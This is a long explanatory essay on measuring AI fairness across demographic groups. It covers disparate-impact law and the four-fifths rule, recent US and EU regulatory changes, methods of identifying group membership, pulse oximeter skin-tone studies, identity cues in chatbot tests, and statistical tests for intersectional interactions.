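The four-fifths rule belongs to a legal doctrine called disparate impact, which can make a neutral-looking practice unlawful because of its effects, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The US Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded a larger share of Black workers than white workers without being significantly related to job performance. Congress added the doctrine to Title VII in 1991.

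The federal government has been abandoning disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give such cases low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department went further. Its Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. The opinion argues that employers who can be liable for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid such results. Its main example is the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better on it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding the results was discrimination.

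The opinion would still allow unequal results as evidence of hidden intentional discrimination. The person complaining would have to show which practice caused the gap, and an employer could defend the practice by citing any rational business purpose. A pooled audit is even less useful under this narrower view because it can't connect a gap to a particular decision.

Other agencies have followed. The Education Department rescinded its disparate-impact rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, as Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. The EEOC has also moved to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines. In its agenda, it projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

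New York takes its categories from the EEO-1 form, which the EEOC voted in July 2026 to propose ending. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the form risks pushing companies to justify discrimination in the name of diversity (Savage and Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting rule*). Commissioner Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, replied that employers and investigators need the data, including for new state requirements, according to the law firm Seyfarth. If the EEOC does abolish the form, New York will probably have to define the categories itself.

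None of this has repealed the disparate-impact doctrine. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the Justice Department's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in legislation. People can still sue employers, and states can enforce their own laws. In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general, including those of New York, California and Illinois, insisted in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that the protections remain enforceable. They also argued that examining unequal effects can expose well-disguised intentional discrimination, a point the Justice Department accepts.

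A court case in California will test how far vendors are liable. Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than 100 rejections, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Dunham reports that the judge has ruled that Workday can count as an employer under federal law because it screens applicants for its clients.

The two sides disagree about what a difference between groups proves, but both accept that the law protects people from discrimination by race and sex. An evaluator can therefore keep using protected classes as its list of groups to report, even where a low impact ratio no longer leads to a federal investigation.

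### Why use a legal list

A legal list has more legitimacy than one written by a developer, because elected lawmakers chose it and courts can settle disputes about it. Using a legal list also avoids having to decide which groups are disadvantaged enough to count. Title VII protects everyone from race and sex discrimination, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2025 that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard. A safety evaluation based on traits rather than on disadvantaged groups would have to include men, Americans and Christians, who were among the groups chatbots protected least from hateful requests.

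Shared categories also make results comparable. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits from 11 auditors into one dataset largely because the law had specified the groups. They still found that auditors interpreted the categories differently, so a list also needs definitions and a fixed calculation. With a fixed list, a regulator can quickly see whether a report omits a group, which it can't do if every developer writes its own list.

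In New York, this advantage has so far been mostly theoretical. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published. That is a reason to enforce the law better, and a rule that let employers choose the groups would be at least as hard to enforce.

### What a legal list misses

New York's audits don't have to cover disability, age or pregnancy, though discrimination based on them has long been a concern in hiring. The audits can therefore leave out two of the three traits in Mobley's lawsuit. Industry lobbying contributed to this narrow focus, according to research by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Audits*. This weakens the claim that the list is legitimate because elected lawmakers wrote it.

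An evaluator can respond by using a broader law. The attorneys general's guidance lists religion, disability, sexuality and age, among other traits. But even the broadest list of protected classes omits people who write in a dialect and people who own no private car charger, and these can be the groups most likely to suffer a particular failure. Gerchick and colleagues also found that nearly every auditor reported only the groups that the law required. Evaluators can easily stop at the legal minimum, especially when reporting an extra group can only bring bad publicity.

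Racial categories that make sense in one country may not in another. Pymetrics asked applicants around the world to describe themselves using US government categories, although more of them came from London than from any other city. As Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, those categories may not include the ones people would use for themselves or that fit their country. "Asian" includes applicants from both Mumbai and Tokyo, and doesn't distinguish them by caste or religion. Using each country's own legal categories would help, but the results would no longer be comparable across countries.

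The hardest objection for safety evaluators to answer is that New York designed its audit for hiring. An employer makes one decision about each applicant, the applicant wants to be selected, and a form often records race and sex. But a chatbot may answer the same person hundreds of times without knowing their age or race, and a refusal can be the right response or the wrong one. The output may also harm someone it describes who never used the chatbot.

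The impact ratio is particularly unsuitable for rare failures. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations about self-harm with teenagers and 0.1% of those with adults. It responds safely in 99% of the conversations with teenagers and 99.9% of those with adults, so the impact ratio is 99 ÷ 99.9 = 0.99. This ratio easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though the teenagers are ten times as likely to get dangerous advice.

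This is a reason not to borrow the formula, but an evaluator can still use the legal list. Many laws protect religion, race and age, which are also obvious traits to compare in tests for hateful text and self-harm advice. The list works well as a minimum that a developer can't shorten, provided the evaluator adds the groups that the particular harm suggests.

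## Finding out who belongs to a group

An evaluator can determine who belongs to each group by asking people, consulting official records, relying on observers, or inferring membership from a name, address, photograph or dialect. These methods measure different things, so they can produce different results for the same person even when nobody has made a mistake. For example, a transgender man may call himself a man and look like one to strangers, while his birth certificate lists him as female.

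| Method | What it measures | Who it misses | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking people | How people describe themselves | Those who decline or can't be reached | Ill-fitting options, false answers |
| Official records | The category an authority assigned | Those with no record, or a blank one | Outdated or imposed categories |
| Observers' perception | How someone looks or sounds to others | Those whose trait is not visible or audible | Answers vary with the observer |
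| Inference | Resemblance to a typical member | Members without the typical sign | Includes outsiders who have the sign |

### Race and skin tone

Barocas and colleagues distinguish social constructs, such as race and gender, from observable properties, such as skin tone, hairstyle and glasses. Social constructs are categories that people created, and their boundaries vary with time and place. Results by social construct show who bears the burden of a failure, while results by observable property help to find its cause. Observable properties still need definitions, and Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair has to be to count as "short".

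Pulse oximeters are a case where the observable property, skin tone, is the better choice. They clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen by shining two wavelengths of light through the finger. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* describes experiments on live pigs in which pigment made the red-light signal less sensitive to changes in oxygen. Because pigment causes this loss of sensitivity, race can predict it only as far as race predicts skin tone.

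*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) tested five pulse oximeter models that England's health service had given to covid patients for home use. It checked 11,018 readings from 903 intensive-care patients against blood samples. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

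That small shift matters near a threshold. Official guidance was for patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. When a patient's true level was 92% or lower, the devices read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements on dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin, depending on the model. False alarms were less common on dark skin.

Martin and colleagues measured skin tone with a spectrophotometer, an instrument that records the colour of reflected light. They converted its readings for lightness (*L*) and yellowness (*b*) into an angle:

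skin-tone angle = arctan((*L* − 50) ÷ *b*)

A patient with *L* = 65 and *b* = 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With *L* = 35 and the same *b*, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark.

Ethnicity would have been a poor substitute for measured skin tone. The researchers had no recorded ethnicity for 166 of the 903 patients (18%), but they could measure everyone's skin. Skin tone also varies widely within the Black and Asian Indian communities, according to *Smartphone tristimulus colorimetry for skin-tone analysis at common pulse oximetry anatomical sites*. A device that fails the darkest-skinned Asian patients could therefore look only slightly inaccurate for Asian patients as a whole. Clinicians still use self-reported race because health records don't consistently include skin tone.

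Martin and colleagues note that no method of measuring skin tone is a gold standard. They say the angle depends on which part of the body the instrument touches, and that colour charts and the Fitzpatrick scale used in *Gender Shades* have known flaws. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US FDA recommended that manufacturers use both the angle and the Monk Skin Tone Scale, a chart with ten shades, and include at least 150 participants spread across three skin-tone groups. Its 2013 guidance had asked for ten participants, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

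A difference in accuracy between skin-tone groups can also have a cause other than skin tone. Xiang and colleagues tested programs that detect people in images and found higher accuracy for darker skin, the opposite of what an older dataset called FACET had shown. For one program, the difference disappeared in images where most of the body was visible, so hidden body parts probably explain much of it. To find this, an evaluator would have to record how much of the body is visible as well as skin tone.

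### Asking people

Xiang and colleagues' Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) is a good example of self-identification because they published a detailed account of how they collected it. They asked for pronouns instead of gender identity, since people usually share their pronouns more openly. They also asked for ancestry, which they considered more stable than racial categories, which differ between countries. Participants could choose from 20 subregions in five regions.

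Fixed answer choices are easy to count but may not fit everyone. Open answers let people describe themselves, but they can produce dozens of groups with one member each. FHIBE offered both, but kept the written answers private and coded them all as "Not Listed". This protected participants but put people who had given different answers into one category. Written answers are more useful for improving the next questionnaire than for computing a failure rate.

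People may also choose several answers. New York's hiring audits place anyone who reports more than one race in a single category, which hides whether the tool treats people of Black and white ancestry differently from people of Asian and white ancestry. Xiang and colleagues instead counted each participant in every group that participant chose. This keeps more information, but the groups overlap, so their sizes add up to more than the number of participants and their results are not independent. A participant who chose only "Africa" counted towards every African subregion, including those the person had no connection to.

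The way people describe themselves can change over time, and so can the official categories. FHIBE's photographs date from 2011 to 2024, so participants described everything except their ancestry separately for each image. The US census first let people choose more than one race in 2000. An evaluator who repeats a test years later should keep the earlier questions and answers, because a change in who counts as a member of a group can look like a change in the system.

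Non-response causes errors when the people who decline to answer differ from those who answer. Suppose 70% of a group's members state their membership, and the system fails 5% of the time for them and 15% of the time for the other 30%. The group's true failure rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 15% = 8%, but the evaluator measures 5%. Testing more people who are willing to answer won't correct the error.

Some people don't want to be counted, and guessing their group would override that choice. It is better to offer "prefer not to say" and publish how many people chose it. FHIBE's questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and the researchers released only totals. FHIBE participants can withdraw their data at any time and keep their payment. The researchers have promised to replace withdrawn images where possible to preserve the dataset's size and diversity.

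Participants can also lie. The vendors that recruited people for Xiang and colleagues paid more for groups that were hard to find, so people had a reason to submit someone else's photographs. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 suspicious images, then checked 400 of the remaining 2,017 people by hand and found 14 (3.5%) whose pictures were already online. The removed images were more likely to show older people, lighter-skinned people and people of European, American or Oceanian ancestry, so the checks also changed the mix of groups.

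The dataset includes only adults who could pass a short English test. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 4% from Europe. The images cost nearly $308,500, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. That comes to roughly $74 for each of the 10,318 published images, not counting researchers' salaries.

The models most often did best on people aged 18 to 29, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry. They more often did worst on people aged 50 or over, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. But individual models differed. Of two face detectors, RetinaFace did worst on men with fairly light skin and African ancestry, while MTCNN did best on women with the same skin type and ancestry (with gender based on pronouns).

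Self-reported traits were most informative when used together with descriptions of the images. Face detectors were less accurate for people who use "he" pronouns, and baldness was part of the reason for one detector, RetinaFace. Models that divide a face into its parts did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. A developer could act on either finding without collecting more pictures of a particular demographic group.

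### Records, observers and inference

Official records can cover people the evaluator cannot contact. Barocas and colleagues point out that using these records assumes the authority's category is valid and appropriate, which is doubtful when someone rejects the gender on an identity document. Records also contain only what an institution chose to write down, so a school may know its pupils' ages but probably not which dialect they use with a chatbot.

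Observers can label old photographs or recordings, but their answers depend on who they are. *A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgements about faces, warns that its annotators were demographically unbalanced and that their judgements may not generalise to people unlike them. In FHIBE's quality checks, annotators at different vendors agreed on only about 70% of labels for visible traits such as hair type. Observers also need sensible categories. *About Face* (2021), a survey of face-recognition evaluations, describes a dataset that was intended for training unbiased systems but sorts all human ethnic origins into three categories.

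How others perceive a person's group is the right thing to measure when the harm depends on that perception. If a security guard decides whom to stop after a camera raises an alert, the guard's impression of someone's race may matter more than that person's own description. In the FHIBE dataset, checkers could add their own label for visible traits but not overwrite the participant's, so users can compare the two.

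Inferring group membership with a model is cheap and covers nearly everyone, but the mistakes are rarely random. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, often misjudged the gender of people in the FHIBE image dataset who had unconventional hairstyles, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, got pronouns wrong about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he". If an evaluator used either model to label a test set, the model's errors would affect the results.

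Names, addresses and dialects have similar weaknesses. A name can suggest social class as well as race, and an address describes a neighbourhood better than it describes a person. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and some of its speakers aren't Black. Barocas and colleagues add the ethical objection that treating a sign as shared by all members of a group, or as unique to them, can stigmatise people.

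### How wrong labels change the result

Suppose a system's true failure rate is 20% for group B and 5% for group A. An evaluator infers membership from addresses. Of the people labelled B, 30% belong to A, and of those labelled A, 5% belong to B. The observed failure rates are:

- Labelled B: 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 5% = 15.5%
- Labelled A: 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

Wrong group labels shrink the observed gap between two groups to the true gap multiplied by one minus the sum of the two groups' shares of wrong labels. If 30% of the labels in one group and 5% in the other are wrong, a true gap of 15 percentage points appears as 15 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 9.75 points. Adding test cases would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

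If the evaluator can ask a random sample from each labelled group about their membership, they can estimate how many labels are wrong. Dividing the measured gap of 9.75 points by 0.65 then recovers the true gap of 15. This also widens the margin of error from ±3 points to about ±4.6, before allowing for uncertainty in the shares of wrong labels.

Mislabelling affects small groups most. Suppose a method correctly labels 90% of B's members and 95% of A's. If B is half the population, only about 5% of the people labelled B actually belong to A. If B is a tenth of the population, 33% do, because A has more members to mislabel. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a method tested in one city will work as well in another, where the group's share of the population may differ.

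The correction also assumes that mislabelled people experience the same failure rate as the rest of their true group. This is often false when the sign used for labelling also affects how well the system works. Suppose half of group B writes in a dialect and the system fails them 30% of the time, but it fails the other half only 10% of the time. The group's true rate is 20%, but an evaluator who identifies members by their dialect will measure 30%.

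### Identity signals in chatbot tests

Many chatbot tests involve no real users, so there are no group members to identify. The evaluator writes a request and adds a signal of the sender's identity, as in OpenAI's study of names. This measures how the model reacts to the signal, which may differ from how it treats the group's members.

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four signals of race: a first name, African American English, an earlier conversation with a real person from the group, and an explicit label such as "User is a Black male". It tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, legal or salary advice. The correct answers did not depend on race or gender.

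For each prompt, the researchers calculated how much a signal of the user's race changed the answer. The type of signal affected the answers more than the race it indicated. When they used the same type of signal for Black and white users, the changes were almost identical, with an average correlation of 0.98. When they used different types for the same race, the correlation was only 0.66.

The choice of signal could even reverse the conclusion about which race the model favoured. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals produced opposite results, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. About a third of the individual results for race (32.4%) disagreed with the direction found using most signals. The majority isn't necessarily right, so this figure is a better measure of inconsistency than of error.

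The models often failed to infer a user's race from the signal they were given. Llama and GPT-5.2 identified over 99% of users as Black when the signal was an explicit Black label, but under 15% when it was African American English and under 2% when it was an earlier conversation. OLMo never inferred from the dialect that a user was Black, yet the dialect created larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers, so it must have been reacting to something about the language itself.

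Tonneau and colleagues limited the answers to "yes", "no" or a number, so their results may not apply to the tone or detail of a longer reply. They also had no white equivalent of African American English, so they compared it with standard English. They recommend using several realistic signals and reporting each result separately, which is sensible because an average could hide opposite effects for different signals.

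To estimate a group's failure rate, an evaluator also needs to know what share of its members use each signal, such as a dialect. Suppose a dialect raises a chatbot's failure rate from 5% to 15%, and 30% of a group's members use that dialect when they write to it. The group's failure rate is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 5% = 8%. The dialect raises the failure rate by 10 points, but the group's rate is only 3 points above that of people who never use the dialect. To find that share, the evaluator needs information about real users, which the law may restrict.

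### Europe's rules on sensitive data

European data protection law normally forbids organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, but ordinary data protection rules still apply to them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, added an exception for bias testing as Article 4a of the EU's AI Act.

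The Act already had such an exception, but only for providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or market them under their own name. Article 4a extends it to deployers, the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A chatbot company or a school can therefore rely on it. Outside high-risk providers, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In every case, the processing must be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must meet six conditions:

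- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- It controls and documents access, and only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data.
- It does not give other parties the data or access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
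- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not do.

The rest of data protection law still applies. In January, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended that the wider exception stay limited to strictly necessary uses, the National Law Review reported. The extension only gives permission and does not require anyone to look for bias.

The first condition probably rules out sensitive data for chatbot tests that can use invented requests. The exception is more useful for studying how a system treats its actual users, but the ban on sharing makes it hard to give the data to an outside auditor, and the deletion rule may force a company to ask users for the data again when it tests its next model. Academic researchers who neither provide nor deploy the system need a different legal basis.

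The AI Act also bans systems that use faces or other biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban, which appears in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not cover labelling a lawfully acquired biometric dataset. A company can therefore label the faces in such a test set by apparent race without breaching this ban, but it can't run a program that guesses each customer's race from a photograph.

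## Deciding which combinations of groups to report

An evaluator who knows people's race, sex and age can report results for each trait separately or for combinations, such as Black women or older men. With more than a few traits, there are too many combinations to report them all, but leaving one out can hide a serious failure. The classic example is a court case about layoffs at General Motors.

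### The General Motors case

Five Black women sued General Motors over its seniority system, which laid off the most recently hired workers first. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc*, Judge Wangelin (1976) ruled that the women could claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". Because General Motors had hired women before 1964, all of them white, he found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate. He also dismissed the race claim and recommended that the women pursue it through another case against the company.

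Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that treating race and sex discrimination separately protects Black women only when their experiences match those of white women or Black men. An evaluator who reports results only by race and by sex can make the same mistake. If a chatbot answers white women and Black men well, its results for all women and for all Black users may look acceptable even though it answers Black women badly.

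Crenshaw also describes a case that went wrong in the opposite way. A Black woman named Moore sued Hughes Helicopter over promotions. The courts wouldn't let her represent all women because she had complained specifically as a Black woman, so she couldn't use the figures for all women, who held between 1.8% and 6.6% of supervisory jobs. She could use only the figures for Black women, and promoting two of them would have brought their share up to the expected level, so the court found no case. An evaluator should publish a combined group's results alongside those of the broader groups it belongs to, because a small group's results may be weak evidence by themselves.

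Other American courts have accepted claims based on a combination of traits, and California has now put the idea into law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1137 (Smallwood-Cuevas)* (2024) explains that the bill bans discrimination based on a combination of two or more protected traits, as well as on each trait separately. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, according to *Senate Bill 1137*, by the law firm Jackson Lewis. New York's hiring audits must also include combinations, but only of sex with race.

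### How quickly combinations multiply

Judge Wangelin feared the creation of many new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". Whatever the legal merits of that concern, the number of combinations is a real problem for evaluators. *n* yes/no traits produce 2ⁿ combinations, so three traits give 8 groups and ten give 1,024.

Traits with more than two values make the number grow faster. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count the groups for a modest European list of three yes/no traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities:

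2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592

A test set of 10,000 cases, spread evenly, would have about four cases per group. The list doesn't include age, and adding six age bands would bring the total to 15,552 groups.

This total includes only groups defined by every trait on the list. An evaluator may also want broader groups, such as Roma women of any nationality. Counting "any" as an extra value of each trait gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 13 = 14,040 groups, or 14,039 without the one that contains everybody. Combining only two traits at a time gives a much more manageable 327 groups. The smallest of these, which combine one ethnic background with one nationality, would have about 93 cases each if the 10,000 were spread evenly.

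### Bad results and interactions

Audits often confuse whether a system serves a combined group badly with whether combining the traits has an effect beyond their separate effects, which statisticians call an interaction. The table shows three invented patterns of chatbot failure rates, in per cent.

| Pattern | Younger, standard English | Older, standard English | Younger, dialect | Older, dialect | Interaction |
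|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Only the combination fails | 2 | 2 | 2 | 9 | +7 |
| Effects cancel out | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | −7 |

When the effects add up, being older raises the failure rate by 3 percentage points and writing in a dialect raises it by 4. The two together should give 2 + 3 + 4 = 9%, which is what older dialect writers get. The interaction is the difference between the actual rate and this prediction:

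interaction = rate with both traits − rate with only one − rate with only the other + rate with neither

When only the combination fails, older dialect writers also have a 9% failure rate, but the interaction is 9 − 2 − 2 + 2 = 7 points. A developer could solve the additive problem by improving the chatbot separately for older people and for dialects, but if only the combination fails, neither group has a general problem to fix. When the effects cancel out, the interaction is large even though the chatbot serves the combined group as well as anyone.

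In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), Kanubala and Valera use the same formula to distinguish three kinds of discrimination. They call it "multiple" when separate effects add up, "intersectional" when the harm comes only from the interaction, and "compounded" when both occur.

*Gender Shades* found compounded failures by this definition. If the effects of skin tone and gender had only added up, the error rates for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7% for Microsoft, 5.9% for Face++ and 18.8% for IBM. The interaction between skin tone and gender made the actual rates about 13 to 29 percentage points higher.

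Whether two traits interact can depend on whether their effects are measured in percentage points or as ratios. Suppose the failure rate is 1% for people with neither trait, 2% for people with only the first, 3% for people with only the second, and 6% for people with both. In percentage points, the traits add 1 and 2 points separately, which predicts a rate of 4% for people with both. The actual rate is 2 points higher, so the traits interact. As ratios, the traits double and triple the rate, which predicts 6%, so there is no interaction. Percentage points are usually better for a safety evaluation because they translate directly into the number of extra failures.

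### Testing pairs of traits in language models

Many audits of language models call a combination of traits intersectional if its results differ more from a reference group's than the results for either trait alone do. Additive effects can easily meet this criterion, and *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how often audits mistake them for interactions.

Suppose a model rates people's anxiety and depression from short descriptions. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher for anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher for depression. It gives a Muslim woman both increases and nothing else. With the two scales as perpendicular axes, her distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. This is more than the Hindu woman's 3 or the Muslim man's 4, so the usual criterion flags Muslim women as an intersectional group, even though gender and religion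 don't interact in these ratings.

The criterion can also miss real interactions. If being a woman raises a score and being Muslim lowers it by about as much, the two effects nearly cancel. A Muslim woman's score could then differ from the additive prediction and still be closer to the reference than the score for either trait alone.

Rahul and colleagues' alternative, ADDIS, compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects. It fits a regression with no interaction terms:

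predicted answer = constant + effects of gender, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste

It then measures how much the average answers for a pair, such as poor women, differ from the average prediction. Including all six traits prevents a false interaction when, for example, the women of one religion in the sample happen to be poorer than usual.

ADDIS creates 2,000 artificial datasets to estimate how large a distance could arise by chance. It keeps each answer the regression predicted but randomly flips the sign of the remainder, the part of the real answer that the regression couldn't explain. This preserves the effects of single traits but cancels any interaction. ADDIS then adjusts each pair's distance for the pair's size and finds the largest adjusted distance in each artificial dataset. It flags a real pair only if its adjusted distance exceeds the largest one in 95% of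 the artificial datasets. This is meant to keep the chance of any false flag in the whole audit to about 5%.

### How well the tests work

Rahul and colleagues wrote 10,000 descriptions of invented Indian people and had language models answer 82 personality and mental-health questions about each one. The descriptions included 738 pairs of groups with at least 50 people. They first tested the methods on 150 synthetic datasets built from the models' real answers but with all interactions removed, so every flag in these datasets was false.

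The usual criterion produced an average of 66.1 false flags per dataset, and ADDIS produced 0.09. Most of this difference came from the significance test, since the usual criterion also produced very few false flags when combined with ADDIS's test. Audits that use the usual criterion typically test whether identity has any effect, and ordinary additive effects pass that test easily.

When the researchers planted interactions of known size in the datasets, the repaired criterion recovered only 32% of them, while ADDIS recovered 84%. Rahul and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours ADDIS, because the planted pattern copied interactions that ADDIS had found in the models' real answers. An ordinary regression for each question, with an interaction term and suitable standard errors, recovered 76%. These results therefore support comparing pairs with an additive prediction more strongly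 than they support using ADDIS in particular.

ADDIS was less reliable when the researchers rounded answers to the four or five options on a questionnaire, because rounding can create interactions. Suppose an answer has an underlying score of 2.2 and anything above 2.5 rounds to 3. Two traits that each add 0.2 leave the answer at 2 when they occur separately (2.4) but raise it to 3 when they occur together (2.6). ADDIS raised at least one false flag in 20% of the rounded datasets, or 40% if flags on pairs where rounding alone created a detectable interaction count as false. Every other published method the researchers tried raised one in at least 73%, and the regression for each question did so in 99%.

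This problem matters for safety evaluations because a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is an even coarser form of rounding. Two small effects may change a response from "safe" to "unsafe" only when they occur together. The extra failures are real, but an engineer who looks for a cause specific to the combination may not find one.

On real answers from 13 open models, ADDIS flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs (3.0%). The usual criterion flagged 52, and only about nine pairs were on both lists. The answers were whole numbers, so rounding may explain some of ADDIS's flags.

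Pairs of gender identity and sexual orientation produced the largest interactions in every model. Models generally described queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than the two labels separately would predict. The typical difference in anxiety was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and it weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. An interaction can therefore be small, and it is not necessarily harmful.

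Caste showed the opposite problem. Many pairs involving caste had few descriptions, and the audit flagged poor working-class Dalits (members of a group historically treated as "untouchable") in at most two models. The researchers then ran a targeted test in which they took the same descriptions and changed only the caste label, only the class label, or both. They found an interaction between caste and class in 12 of the 13 models.

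Rahul and colleagues warn that their results describe how models respond to labels, and do not measure harm or discrimination against real people in India. They assigned most traits independently to get enough people with each pair of traits, which produced some contradictory descriptions, such as a lesbian man. They tested only pairs, so a flagged pair may reflect an interaction with a third trait.

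### Differential fairness

An evaluator may also want one number for the largest gap between any two combined groups. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, propose a measure called differential fairness. It requires the following for every outcome and every two groups:

*e*^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome in one group) ÷ P(outcome in the other) ≤ *e*^ε

P is the probability of the outcome, and *e* is about 2.718. The smallest ε that meets the condition is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio, so ε is 0 when all groups have identical results. The four-fifths rule corresponds to an ε of 0.223, which is the natural logarithm of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8).

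In Foulds and colleagues' example, a university admits between 68.8% and 93.1% of applicants from each of four groups defined by race and gender. The highest admission rate is 1.35 times the lowest. But the highest rejection rate, 31.3%, is 4.53 times the lowest, 6.9%, so ε is 1.51.

This measure works better than the impact ratio for rare failures because it checks both outcomes. For the chatbot that gives dangerous advice to teenagers ten times as often as to adults, ε is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, even though the impact ratio is close to 1. *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (2019) extends the definition to other measures of a system's performance.

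Differential fairness also limits the gaps between broader groups. The rejection rate for all women is an average of the rates for the different groups of women, so it must be between the lowest and the highest. If ε is low for combinations of traits, it is therefore at least as low for each trait alone, but it can be low for each trait and still be high for their combinations. In the university example, ε is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, but 1.51 for their combinations.

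One weakness of differential fairness for choosing which groups to report is that it doesn't distinguish additive effects from interactions. In the chatbot table, its value, ε, is the natural logarithm of 9 ÷ 2, or 1.50, both when the effects add up and when only the combination fails. Kanubala and Valera confirmed this in simulated loan decisions, where differential fairness and several related measures rose whether the bias was additive or came from an interaction.

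Small groups also strongly affect ε because it depends on the most extreme ratio. If one group has no failures in the test set and another has some, the ratio is infinite. Foulds and colleagues can avoid this by adding a small constant to the counts, but the result then depends partly on the constant.

Kearns and colleagues account for small groups by multiplying each group's gap by its share of the population. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. Suppose a system is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the population. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within a limit of 0.01. The system would pass even if it were wrong about everyone in the group.

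### Whether an additive harm needs its own line

If a report already lists older people and dialect writers separately, and the effects of age and dialect add up, a line for older dialect writers may seem redundant and could even mislead. Kanubala and Valera argue that reporting a gap without its source can lead to the wrong remedy. Here, a developer might collect special training data for older dialect writers when it should be improving the system for all dialects.

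Additive effects can also make a report repetitive. If dialect raises the failure rate by 4 points in every group, dialect writers of every age, sex and religion will have higher failure rates than their peers who write in standard English. Listing every such combination would report one problem many times and make an interaction harder to notice.

Crenshaw's work supports both sides. She wrote that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", which suggests that adding up separate effects misses what matters. But she also wrote that one way Black women experience discrimination is through the combined effects of race and sex discrimination. She compared Black women who face discrimination to a person hit at an intersection by cars from several directions, who needs an ambulance whether or not anyone can establish which driver was responsible.

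That comparison is a good reason to report additive harms. An older dialect writer faces a 9% failure rate whatever the statistical explanation. Suppose the developer considers any rate above 8% unacceptable. The rate is 5% for older people who write in standard English and 6% for younger dialect writers, so only the combined group exceeds the limit. If few older people write in a dialect, the rates for all older people and for all dialect writers may both be below 8%, and a report without the combination would not show the problem.

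Readers can't reliably work out the combined rate themselves unless they know how the traits overlap and that there is no interaction. An audit that finds no significant interaction may have had too few cases to detect one, since detecting an interaction usually takes a much larger sample than detecting a difference between single groups.

A combined group should therefore get its own line if its failure rate is high enough to matter, whether or not there is an interaction. The report can state the additive prediction beside the actual rate. If both are 9%, fixing the separate problems should help. If the actual rate is 9% but the prediction was 2%, evaluators should investigate the combination.

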